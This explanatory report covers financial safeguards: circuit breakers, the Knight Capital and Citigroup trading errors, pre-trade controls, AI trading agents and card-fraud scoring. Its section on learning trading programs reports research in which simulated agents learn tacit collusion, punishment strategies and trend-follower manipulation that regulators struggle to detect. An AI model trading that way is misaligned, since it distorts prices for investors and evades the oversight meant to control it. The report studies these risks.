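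These single-stock pauses began only after a trade had taken place at a bad price. In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called Limit Up-Limit Down, as its *Investor Bulletin* explains. It blocks trades outside a moving band around the share's recent average price. For most of the day the band extends 5% either way for the most widely traded shares and 10% for most others, according to the New York Stock Exchange. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

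The SEC also revised the market-wide circuit breakers, which had existed since 1988 but did not trigger during the Flash Crash. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings a second 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m.

### 24 August 2015: 1,278 pauses in one day

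The price bands had their first severe test on the morning of 24 August 2015, after several days of falling prices around the world. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times, compared with fewer than ten on a usual day, according to Financial Advisor. An SEC commissioner cited an estimate that more than 1,000 of the pauses, about 85%, were in exchange-traded funds, Markets Media reported.

An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and investors can trade the fund itself like a share. Arbitrageurs keep its price close to the value of the basket, but to do this they need to know what the shares are worth and be able to trade them. On the morning of 24 August 2015, safeguards against a sudden sell-off delayed the start of trading in nearly half the underlying shares on the New York Stock Exchange, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.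 Fund prices plunged, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. Each trading halt in a fund then gave arbitrageurs another reason to stay away.

On 24 August 2015, the safeguards probably did some harm. Each one protected a single share or fund, but together they interfered with the arbitrage that normally keeps prices in line. They weren't the only cause, since the SEC also found extreme swings in a fund that tracks Nasdaq companies, even though those companies' shares were trading. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses to a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of waiting orders. Funds that closely followed the S&P 500 were especially likely to pause.

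According to Nadig's *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump* (2015), the SEC's 88-page account contained no policy recommendations. The exchanges have since adjusted the bands several times. In its *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the LULD Plan, which runs the bands, found no need for further recalibration but noted that work was under way on bands for overnight trading.

### March 2020: four market-wide halts

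The revised market-wide breakers triggered for the first time in a real sell-off during the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic.

| Date in March 2020 | Trading halted at | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

All four halts lasted 15 minutes. On three of the days the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt, which is unsurprising, since a halt doesn't change the bad news behind the selling. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened, before most of its shares had started trading.

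In the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges concluded that the breakers had calmed the market "without causing harm". More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices also became less volatile after trading resumed.

But the exchanges were judging their own system, and their advisers came from large trading and investment firms. The same review records some problems. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had been reported after the halts began. The Chicago futures exchange had to manually halt trading after hearing about each halt on a conference call, which took about a minute, and some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. It has since changed its rules so that futures reopen five minutes before shares, which gives stock traders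 a price to go by.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found a more mixed effect. Just after the market reopened, the halts made share prices more volatile and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. They also increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the breakers help stabilise the market overall.

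Critics often object that a breaker creates panic, because traders rush to sell before it stops them. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group, looked for this *magnet effect* in March 2020 and found the opposite, with traders holding back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Four halts in ten days are a small sample, and three came so soon after the market opened that traders had little time to rush. The evidence therefore supports breakers as a limited help rather than a cure, and it comes from a fall with an obvious cause, unlike the Flash Crash.

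### August 2024 and the Korean halts of 2026

On 5 August 2024, weak American employment figures and the unwinding of investments made with borrowed money sent share prices down around the world. The S&P 500 lost 3%, according to NBC Connecticut (2024). That was too small a fall to trigger the US market-wide circuit breakers, but the sell-off did test other countries' rules.

Japan's Nikkei index fell 12.4%, its largest one-day fall since 1987, according to DW's *Japan's Nikkei sees biggest tumble since 1987 crash* (2024). Trading in futures on both of the country's main indexes halted twice, according to Futu's *Both Japanese and South Korean markets experienced multiple circuit breakers*. South Korea stopped share trading on its main market, the KOSPI, and the smaller KOSDAQ. The KOSPI was down 8.1% when its halt began, according to *Black Monday Strikes* (2024). It then fell to nearly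 11% below the previous close, The Korea Times (2024) reported, before ending the day down 8.8%.

The halt didn't stop the fall, though nobody can say how far the index would have dropped without it. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, reports in *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024* (2024) that markets stabilised quickly in the following days.

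In August 2024 the VIX, which measures how much volatility investors expect from the S&P 500, had its largest one-day rise ever. It is calculated from the prices that dealers quote, whether or not anyone trades at them. Todorov and Vilkov (2024), in *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024*, found that part of the rise came from dealers widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. A program that sells whenever the VIX jumps could therefore respond to cautious dealers as if investors were panicking.

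South Korea has since used trading halts much more often. It halted the KOSPI on 28 July 2026 and again the next day, and the second halt was the country's eighth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Before the first of these halts, the exchange had already used a milder curb, the "sidecar", which temporarily restricts program trading, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The index still fell more than 8%. Investors were selling chipmakers' shares, partly because they doubted that heavy spending on AI would pay off, and neither curb addressed their reasons for selling.

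## Knight Capital: a faulty software update that cost $460 million in 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, bought and sold shares by mistake for the first 45 minutes of the trading day. Knight lost more than $460 million. Circuit breakers offer little protection to a firm whose own software malfunctions this way, because they pause trading only after prices have moved too far. The main public account is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

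### The router and the unused code

Knight's order router, SMARS, was a fixed program that received *parent orders* from other parts of the firm's system and split them into smaller *child orders* for exchanges and other trading venues. Such a program has to count the shares it has already bought, or it will keep sending orders after the parent order is filled.

SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved Power Peg's share counter to an earlier point in the program so that another application could use it. This left Power Peg unable to detect when it had filled an order, but nobody retested it. The fault did no harm for seven years because nobody switched Power Peg on.

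In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated Power Peg. Reusing the flag was safe only if Knight updated every server, because "yes" would start the new function on updated servers but Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

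| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs the new code in stages. A technician misses one of the eight servers. |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts sending staff e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. Seven servers handle the new orders correctly, but the eighth keeps sending child orders for parent orders it has already filled. |
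| During the next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the seven correct servers, and Power Peg starts running on those too. |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops sending the orders. |

Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Another part of its order system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

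Going back to the previous version of the software made things worse at Knight, because the old version contained the fault and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it. Reverting is often the safest response to a bad update, and it worked for the A320's flight control software.

### Positions, prices and losses

The router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares, at an average of nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

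The loss works out at about $10 million for each minute the router ran, although it became final only as Knight closed the positions. It was about 7% of the positions' combined value.

In 75 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price changes of more than 5%. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and others got better ones. The loss left Knight with serious capital problems, and in July 2013 its parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

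### What each missing safeguard would have caught

Knight checked orders at earlier stages but had very few checks in the router, the last stage before the market. One control there capped how far an order's price could be from the best available price. It did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included these 212 orders.

The simplest missing safeguard was having a second technician check the installation. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, but the router's team did not. A second technician could have found the missed server before the market opened, and the SEC believed this could have averted the event. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter, and a system for reading the e-mails would have given Knight almost an hour and a half to act.

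Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have caught the fault within moments. If a parent order is for 500 shares and the router has already bought 500, any further child order is a mistake. This check works without anyone knowing about Power Peg or the missed server, so it would also catch faults nobody had anticipated.

A firm-wide limit that could block orders would have acted slightly later. Knight's unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the router. The positions grew by almost $150 million a minute on average, so they would have passed $2 million in about a second. Even a limit of $300 million for the whole firm would have stopped the router after about two minutes. If losses had grown in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost around $20 million by then.

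Knight relied instead on people watching a screen that showed positions after the trades. Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened. But the screen didn't show the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

A kill switch, which some people now propose for AI agents too, would have ended the losses as soon as somebody used it. Knight had no procedure for halting a malfunctioning router, and staff left it connected to the market while they looked for the cause. Halting a router leaves genuine customer orders unfilled, and employees may hesitate if they don't know whether they are allowed to do it.

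A written incident procedure could have required staff to disconnect a faulty system before diagnosing it. Removing the new code from the other seven servers would then have done no harm, because none of them would have been trading.

The SEC identified these gaps in hindsight, which makes them look more obvious than they were. Checking the installation or retesting Power Peg would have prevented this failure. The order comparison and the firm-wide limit seem more valuable, because they would contain almost any fault that made the router trade too much.

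### The market access rule

A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market. The SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010, already required US brokers to have such controls. Most of the rule applied from July 2011, and the rest from the end of November 2011.

The SEC was particularly worried about brokers that let customers send orders to an exchange in the broker's name without any checks. But the rule also covers a broker's own trading. It requires controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that appear erroneous or would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

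The SEC had already described a failure much like Knight's in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It imagined a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20 a share. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the algorithm would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule failed to prevent the loss mainly because it left each broker to judge its own controls. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, a broker does not need a regulator's approval for its software. Knight's staff assessed the firm before the rule took effect and concluded that it complied. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, which could not reveal missing controls. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

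Knight's later reviews of its controls were also flawed. Its written description of the controls omitted a major trading desk until July 2012, and staff disagreed about whether they had to evaluate the controls or just confirm that they existed. In March 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied, because of a drafting error he didn't notice.

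Knight had also missed a warning. In October 2011 one of its desks accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added a check of the test data, but it did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

In Knight's defence, the law firm WilmerHale's client note *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* points out that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule. Some of the duties the SEC said it imposed, such as having a second technician review new code, resembled those in a separate regulation that the SEC had proposed only in 2013. But the rule's text already required controls against duplicate orders and orders beyond a firm's capital limits, and either control could have limited the loss.

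Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). It had lost about that much every 70 seconds, on average, during the 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August, so the trading loss was a far stronger incentive to install proper controls than the fine.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Ten years later, a trader's mistake tested the controls at Citigroup in London. On 2 May 2022 the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the dollar value. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket came to about $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms.

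The trader checked the value, but a price feed was down and the software had substituted a price of −1. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended amount. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but most were soft blocks, which the trader dismissed with one click. A final pop-up showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

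| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| Trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| Trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended after selling began | $163 billion |
| Remained free to trade until the trader cancelled | About $25 billion |
| Citigroup actually sold | $1.4 billion |

The automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the order, but the remainder was still more than 400 times the intended sale. Citigroup sold only a small part of it because the algorithm was spreading the sales over the day and the trader cancelled the order after 14 minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and before the cancellation a broad index of European shares had briefly fallen to just over 4% below its previous close.

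A hard block on the total value of a basket would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, but the bank had not extended it to London. Another control, which suspends a share when its price moves too far, was too loose because staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and nobody had reviewed it since.

The Citigroup team that usually monitored such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trader placed the order. That desk did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While Citigroup was selling, its staff were calling colleagues and checking news services to find out why the market was falling.

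The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, fined it another £33.9 million for failings that went back to 2018. Germany's regulator, BaFin, added almost €13 million (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). At the exchange rates in Zawya's *Citigroup fined 14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses*, the fines total about $92 million, nearly twice the trading loss, while Knight's penalty was less than 3% of its loss.

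The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also describes an earlier failure at Citigroup that was much more like Knight's. In January 2021 the bank turned off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. A software bug also turned off the router's check for duplicate orders. That May, the router generated 1,066,493 child orders for a single share, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed before Citigroup's monitoring teams did, because the teams' alerts came from the check that the bug had turned off.

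Citigroup fixed the router within two days, and after the 2022 error it installed the missing basket limit in London within two weeks. It set that limit at $4 billion, which would still allow a basket almost 70 times the size of the one the trader intended. But it also added a block based on each share's usual trading volume and cut the maximum for a single share from $2 billion to $250 million.

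### Reviews of trading controls since the Citigroup error

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many applied these controls at their own gateways, so an order that failed a check could not leave the firm. Knight's router lacked this protection.

The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes more weaknesses in how firms managed their software. Some had outdated or unclear procedures for testing and installing algorithms, and some had not established who was responsible for each control. At some firms, compliance staff did not understand the controls well. The FCA asked two firms to attest formally that they would make progress.

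This is encouraging but limited evidence. The FCA relied on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings, which do not guarantee that a control will work during a real failure. The sample was also small. Even if the FCA had picked the ten firms at random, finding no inadequate controls among them would be compatible with about a quarter of all such firms having inadequate controls.

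Reviews elsewhere have been less favourable. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, found that most investment firms had pre-trade controls but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025). CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* reports that ESMA published non-binding guidance in February 2026. In the United States, FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, still finds firms that set unreasonable capital and credit limits under the market access rule, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*.

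Pre-trade controls therefore seem to have become more common since 2012, but firms still set some of them too loosely or fail to apply them everywhere. Nobody publishes how many erroneous orders get past the controls per million orders sent, so the reviews cannot show how much safer automated trading has become.

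## Trading programs that learn: collusion and herding

A simple limit could have blocked most of the orders that Knight and Citigroup sent by mistake. Pre-trade controls offer much less protection against learned models whose orders all look reasonable. Such models could learn to avoid competing with one another, or could all sell at once because they are so alike. Both dangers are well established in theory, but there is little evidence of either from real markets.

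### How widely firms use learned models

A learned model can predict how a share price will move over the next few seconds or days, or decide how to split a large order so that it moves the price less. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a shift from programs that carry out human decisions to programs that make the decisions. Developers first trained such programs by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, and now also use agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

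Finance firms have adopted agents quickly but rarely let them act freely. The Bank of England and the FCA published a survey in October 2026, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the main results:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
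| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

Another survey, by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 52% of finance firms use agentic AI, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. These figures are for firms, not trades, and cover much more than trading. In the 2024 edition of the British survey, 50 of the 118 respondents were UK banks (Bank of England, 2024, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*). Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*).

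### How simulated traders learn to hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests what happens when several learning programs trade in the same simulated market. In each round, each program receives an asset's true value and chooses how much to buy or sell. Other orders arrive at random. A market maker who doesn't know the asset's value sets the price based on the total orders. When a program buys, it pushes up the price, which reduces its own profit and its rivals'.

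The programs might earn more by not competing. Suppose two programs have information that a share priced at $100 is worth $112, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy.

| | A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Only B holds back | 4,500 | 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

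Both traders earn more if both hold back, but each then has an incentive to buy more. Human traders could secretly agree to hold back, but the programs in the simulation could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. For each situation s and order size x, a program stores an estimate, Q, of the profit it can expect in the long run. After each round it adjusts that estimate:

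new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

A higher α makes the program learn faster, and a higher ρ gives future profits more weight. The program usually chooses the order with the highest Q but sometimes tries another at random.

Dou and colleagues found that the programs learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than competing traders would. In some markets they did this through punishment. A program holds back as long as the price stays close to what it would be if everyone held back, and trades aggressively for a while if the price moves too far from that level. In the example, A gains an extra $2,250 by buying 4,500 shares once, but then loses $2,000 in every round in which both compete, so two rounds of punishment are enough to outweigh the gain.

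Punishment works only if the price shows what rivals have done, and it doesn't when random orders move the price too much. The programs learned this strategy when there was little random trading and many investors ignored information about the asset's value.

In other conditions, the programs held back because of a learning error that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Suppose B buys 4,000 shares and random orders move the price up or down by $5, with equal probability. If A also buys 4,000, it either earns $36,000 or loses $4,000, for an average profit of $16,000. If it buys 3,000, it earns $30,000 or nothing, for an average of $15,000. The larger order is better on average, but a few unlucky rounds can make it look worse. The program then mostly stops placing it, so it rarely gets the results that would correct the mistake. A lucky streak does less lasting harm because the program keeps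 placing the order and learns its true average profit.

The profit on large orders depends more on luck, so the programs are more likely to abandon them. Programs that learn in the same way make the same mistake, and all end up trading too little. A better learning method might fix this error, but it could also make programs better at punishing rivals.

Either way, prices become less informative. In the example, the price is $6 below the share's true value when both programs hold back, compared with $4 when they compete. Dou and colleagues found that liquidity can fall too.

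### Programs that plan ahead

Dou and Goldstein have since studied traders that plan several moves ahead. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* models a market with positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. A few informed traders can exploit these investors by buying heavily at the same time, waiting for them to push the price higher, and then selling. They can do the same in reverse when prices fall. Arbitrageurs would normally trade against such a bubble, but in the model they can do so only to a limited extent.

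Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes this as a way for AI speculators to manipulate trend-followers. The speculators collude by trading more aggressively, whereas the Q-learning programs colluded by trading less, so a regulator that looked only for unusually cautious trading would miss the speculators' collusion.

### Evidence from real markets

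Collusion between trading programs that learn would be hard to detect in a real market. Investigators can't look for incriminating messages if the programs never communicate. They also can't easily tell whether a program is holding back from profitable trades, because they don't know its estimate of an asset's value. The evidence for this kind of collusion therefore comes mainly from models and simulations.

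The closest real-world comparison comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices and how fast it reacted to rivals. Profit margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one used the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase took about a year to appear, which is consistent with the programs slowly learning not to undercut each other.

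This is fairly strong evidence that the software weakened competition. If it had simply predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. But the researchers inferred who used the software and could not see how it set prices, so they could not show that it had learned to collude.

Petrol stations also differ from stock markets in ways that make collusion easier. A station has a few nearby rivals that display their prices publicly, while a stock market has thousands of mostly anonymous traders, any of whom can take a profit that others leave behind. But a few firms can do most of the fast trading, as they did in the futures market where the Flash Crash began.

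People have also coordinated prices in a large stock market. Christie and Schultz reported in 1994 that dealers in 70 of 100 actively traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The dealers could telephone one another, so the case doesn't show that programs could do the same without communicating.

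Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling the simulated behaviour collusion, because collusion means a secret agreement and Dou and colleagues say there was no agreement, communication or intent. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) uses the more cautious term "pseudo-collusive".

Brown's objection matters for deciding whether anyone has done something wrong, but a distorted price affects investors the same way whether or not anyone intended it. Any large trader holds back somewhat to avoid moving the price, but Dou and colleagues compare the programs with competing traders who already do this, and the programs still earn more.

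### Herding

Herding happens when many traders buy or sell the same things at the same time. Trading programs that learn can herd without reacting to one another, because they were trained on similar data or are built on the same model.

Suppose 100 funds each use a model that wrongly signals a sale of $10 million of shares on 5% of days. If the errors are independent, about five funds sell on an average day, and 20 or more sell together only about once in ten million days. If all the funds use the same model, all 100 sell on the same 5% of days, dumping $1 billion of shares each time, and none sell on the other days. Each model's error rate is the same in both cases, so a firm that tested only its own model would not notice the difference.

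*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* argues that a market design that copes well with random errors may not cope with shared ones. A market can produce good prices even when individual traders make mistakes, as long as those mistakes are independent and tend to cancel out.

Something like this happened in August 2007, when hedge funds that used statistical models to pick shares lost heavily at the same time. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, by Khandani and Lo, tests a simple strategy of buying recent losers and selling recent winners. The strategy lost almost 7% in three days and regained most of that on the fourth. The paper suggests that one or more funds sold quickly to raise cash, which hurt other funds with similar holdings and made them sell too. Khandani and Lo couldn't see the funds' trades, so this explanation is a hypothesis, but it shows that herding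 among models is not a new concern.

Competition gives firms a reason to use different models, because a signal becomes less profitable as more traders act on it. This protection against herding would weaken if many firms built their agents on the same few language models.

### The Bank of England's assessment

In May 2024, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that "deep trading agents", trading models that learn, might amplify shocks or collude in ways that are hard to detect (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025, he told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*), but he listed herding among the risks to monitor.

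The Treasury Committee later criticised the Bank for taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden rejected this in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter of 1 April 2026. The Bank was running simulations and analysing scenarios, with a focus on herding that could make sell-offs worse, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Bank's Project Logos puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The Bank is working on it with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

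In her June speech, Breeden went further and questioned whether existing rules were enough. She said they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person could not realistically approve every action. She raised the possibility of safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers saw this as a potential shift after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

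Hall warned again in November 2026 that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). The Financial Policy Committee made a similar assessment that month. It said agents could cause trouble even if each one worked as intended, but considered their use in systemically important functions still limited, Business Quarter reports. It wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority.

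The Bank has therefore become more worried about how trading agents may develop, but its view of the present danger has changed much less. A market-wide kill switch would also be harder to design than one for a single firm. Circuit breakers respond to prices, so they work without anyone knowing what caused a fall. A switch that stopped only AI agents would need a reliable way to identify their orders, and it would remove agents that were buying as well as those selling. It would be little use against programs that collude by trading less, because they distort prices without causing a crash.

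Some traders doubt that any of this is urgent. In St. Clair's *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (2026), they predict that they will keep their jobs for a while because agents could go rogue and human relationships are valuable. They have an interest in believing this, but only a small share of firms give agents broad autonomy, which suggests the traders are right about the present.

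## Card payments: fraud scoring by learned models

Banks have used learned models to screen card payments since the early 1990s, well before trading firms took up machine learning in the 2010s. People and firms in the euro area made 47.8 billion card payments in the second half of 2025, averaging about €39 each, according to the euro area's central bank (ECB, 2026). That is about 3,000 payments a second, so staff can look at only a tiny fraction of them.

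### One payment, from checkout to decision

Suppose a customer who mostly buys groceries and train tickets orders a £600 camera from a website at two in the morning. The shop's payment company sends a request to the bank that issued the card, and the bank has about a second to answer. The request contains the card number, amount, time, country and type of shop, and often some details of the customer's phone or computer. The bank adds what it knows about the account, such as the customer's usual spending.

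Software turns all this into *features*, the numbers a model works with. One feature might be the amount divided by the customer's average payment. Others might count the payments on the card in the past ten minutes or show whether the customer has paid from this device before. One odd feature is weak evidence of fraud, because honest customers sometimes buy cameras at night. But a new device, an unfamiliar shop and three tiny payments a few minutes earlier are together more suspicious, because thieves often test stolen card numbers with small purchases.

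The model combines the features into a score, which the bank can convert into an estimated probability of fraud. Many banks use models made of hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The bank approves payments that score below one threshold and declines those above a higher one. For scores in between, it asks for more proof, usually a code sent to the customer's phone or approval in the banking app. The bank also applies fixed rules alongside the model, such as blocking every payment to a shop it knows is fake.

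The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If p is the probability of fraud, L the loss from letting a fraud through and c the cost of declining an honest payment, then declining is cheaper than approving when

p × L > (1 − p) × c

Suppose a wrong decline costs the bank £5 in lost fees, phone calls and goodwill. The bank should then decline the £600 camera if the probability of fraud is above 0.8%, but a £20 lunch only if the probability is above 20%.

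The first commercial fraud-scoring systems that used learned models were neural networks. HNC Software, which the American credit-scoring company FICO later bought, launched one called Falcon in 1992. In 1994 Ghosh and Reilly described another, which they had tested at Mellon Bank on two months of account activity from after its training period. The model detected about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the bank's rules did, with a twentieth of the false positives. Ghosh and Reilly worked for the company that built it, but testing a model on later payments is still the right method.

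### Why most flagged payments are honest

If 0.1% of a million payments are fraudulent, a model that catches 90% of fraud stops 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent payments. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the 999,000 honest payments, it produces 4,995 false positives. Its precision is then 900 / (900 + 4,995), or about 15%, so it flags more than five honest payments for every fraudulent one it stops.

The middle row of this table is the same model, and the other two rows show plausible results for a looser and a tighter threshold:

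| Threshold | Frauds stopped | Frauds missed | Honest payments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 700 | 300 | 999 | 41% |
| Medium | 900 | 100 | 4,995 | 15% |
| Tight | 970 | 30 | 29,970 | 3% |

Moving from the loose to the medium setting stops 200 more frauds and wrongly flags about 20 more honest payments for each one. Moving from medium to tight stops only 70 more and wrongly flags about 357 more honest payments for each. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives an average loss of £132 per case for purchases made online, by phone or by post. At that figure, the medium setting is worth choosing over the loose one if a wrong flag costs less than about £6.60, but the tight setting is worth choosing over the medium one only if a wrong flag costs less than about 37p. Few wrongly declined purchases cost that little, but asking an honest customer to tap a button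 in an app might. Banks therefore use a lower threshold for requesting extra proof than for declining a payment.

Real base rates are often lower than 0.1%. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* found that 0.068% of remote card payments in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbours) were fraudulent in 2024, as were 0.015% of all card payments. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank compile the report from data that payment companies must submit. With the same error rates, the model's precision would be 11% on remote payments and under 3% on all card payments. The true base rates are somewhat higher, because the official count leaves out fraud that banks blocked.

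A precision of 15% is tolerable when a flag leads to a text message, but much less so when it leads to an accusation of benefit fraud.

### Late answers, missing answers and changing criminals

A bank may not learn for weeks that it approved a fraudulent payment, because the customer has to notice the payment and report it, whereas a pilot knows within seconds if an autopilot has drifted off course. European law gives customers up to 13 months to report the fraud. The newest payments are the most useful for spotting new kinds of fraud, but they are also the most likely to be mislabeled, because fraud that nobody has reported yet is counted as legitimate.

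Declined payments are a worse problem, because many never get a label. The bank can label one if the customer replies to a message and confirms that the payment was genuine. If nobody complains, the bank may have stopped a thief, or the customer may have used another card. A new model trained only on approved payments therefore has no data on how the riskiest payments would have turned out. A bank can get round this by approving a small random sample of the payments it would normally decline, although this means knowingly letting some fraud through. If it approves one in 50, each of these counts for 50 when staff estimate how many declines were mistaken.

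Customers' habits also change. When lockdowns began in 2020, many people who had rarely shopped online started doing so within the same few weeks. A model trained on 2019 data could have scored their purchases as likely uses of stolen cards.

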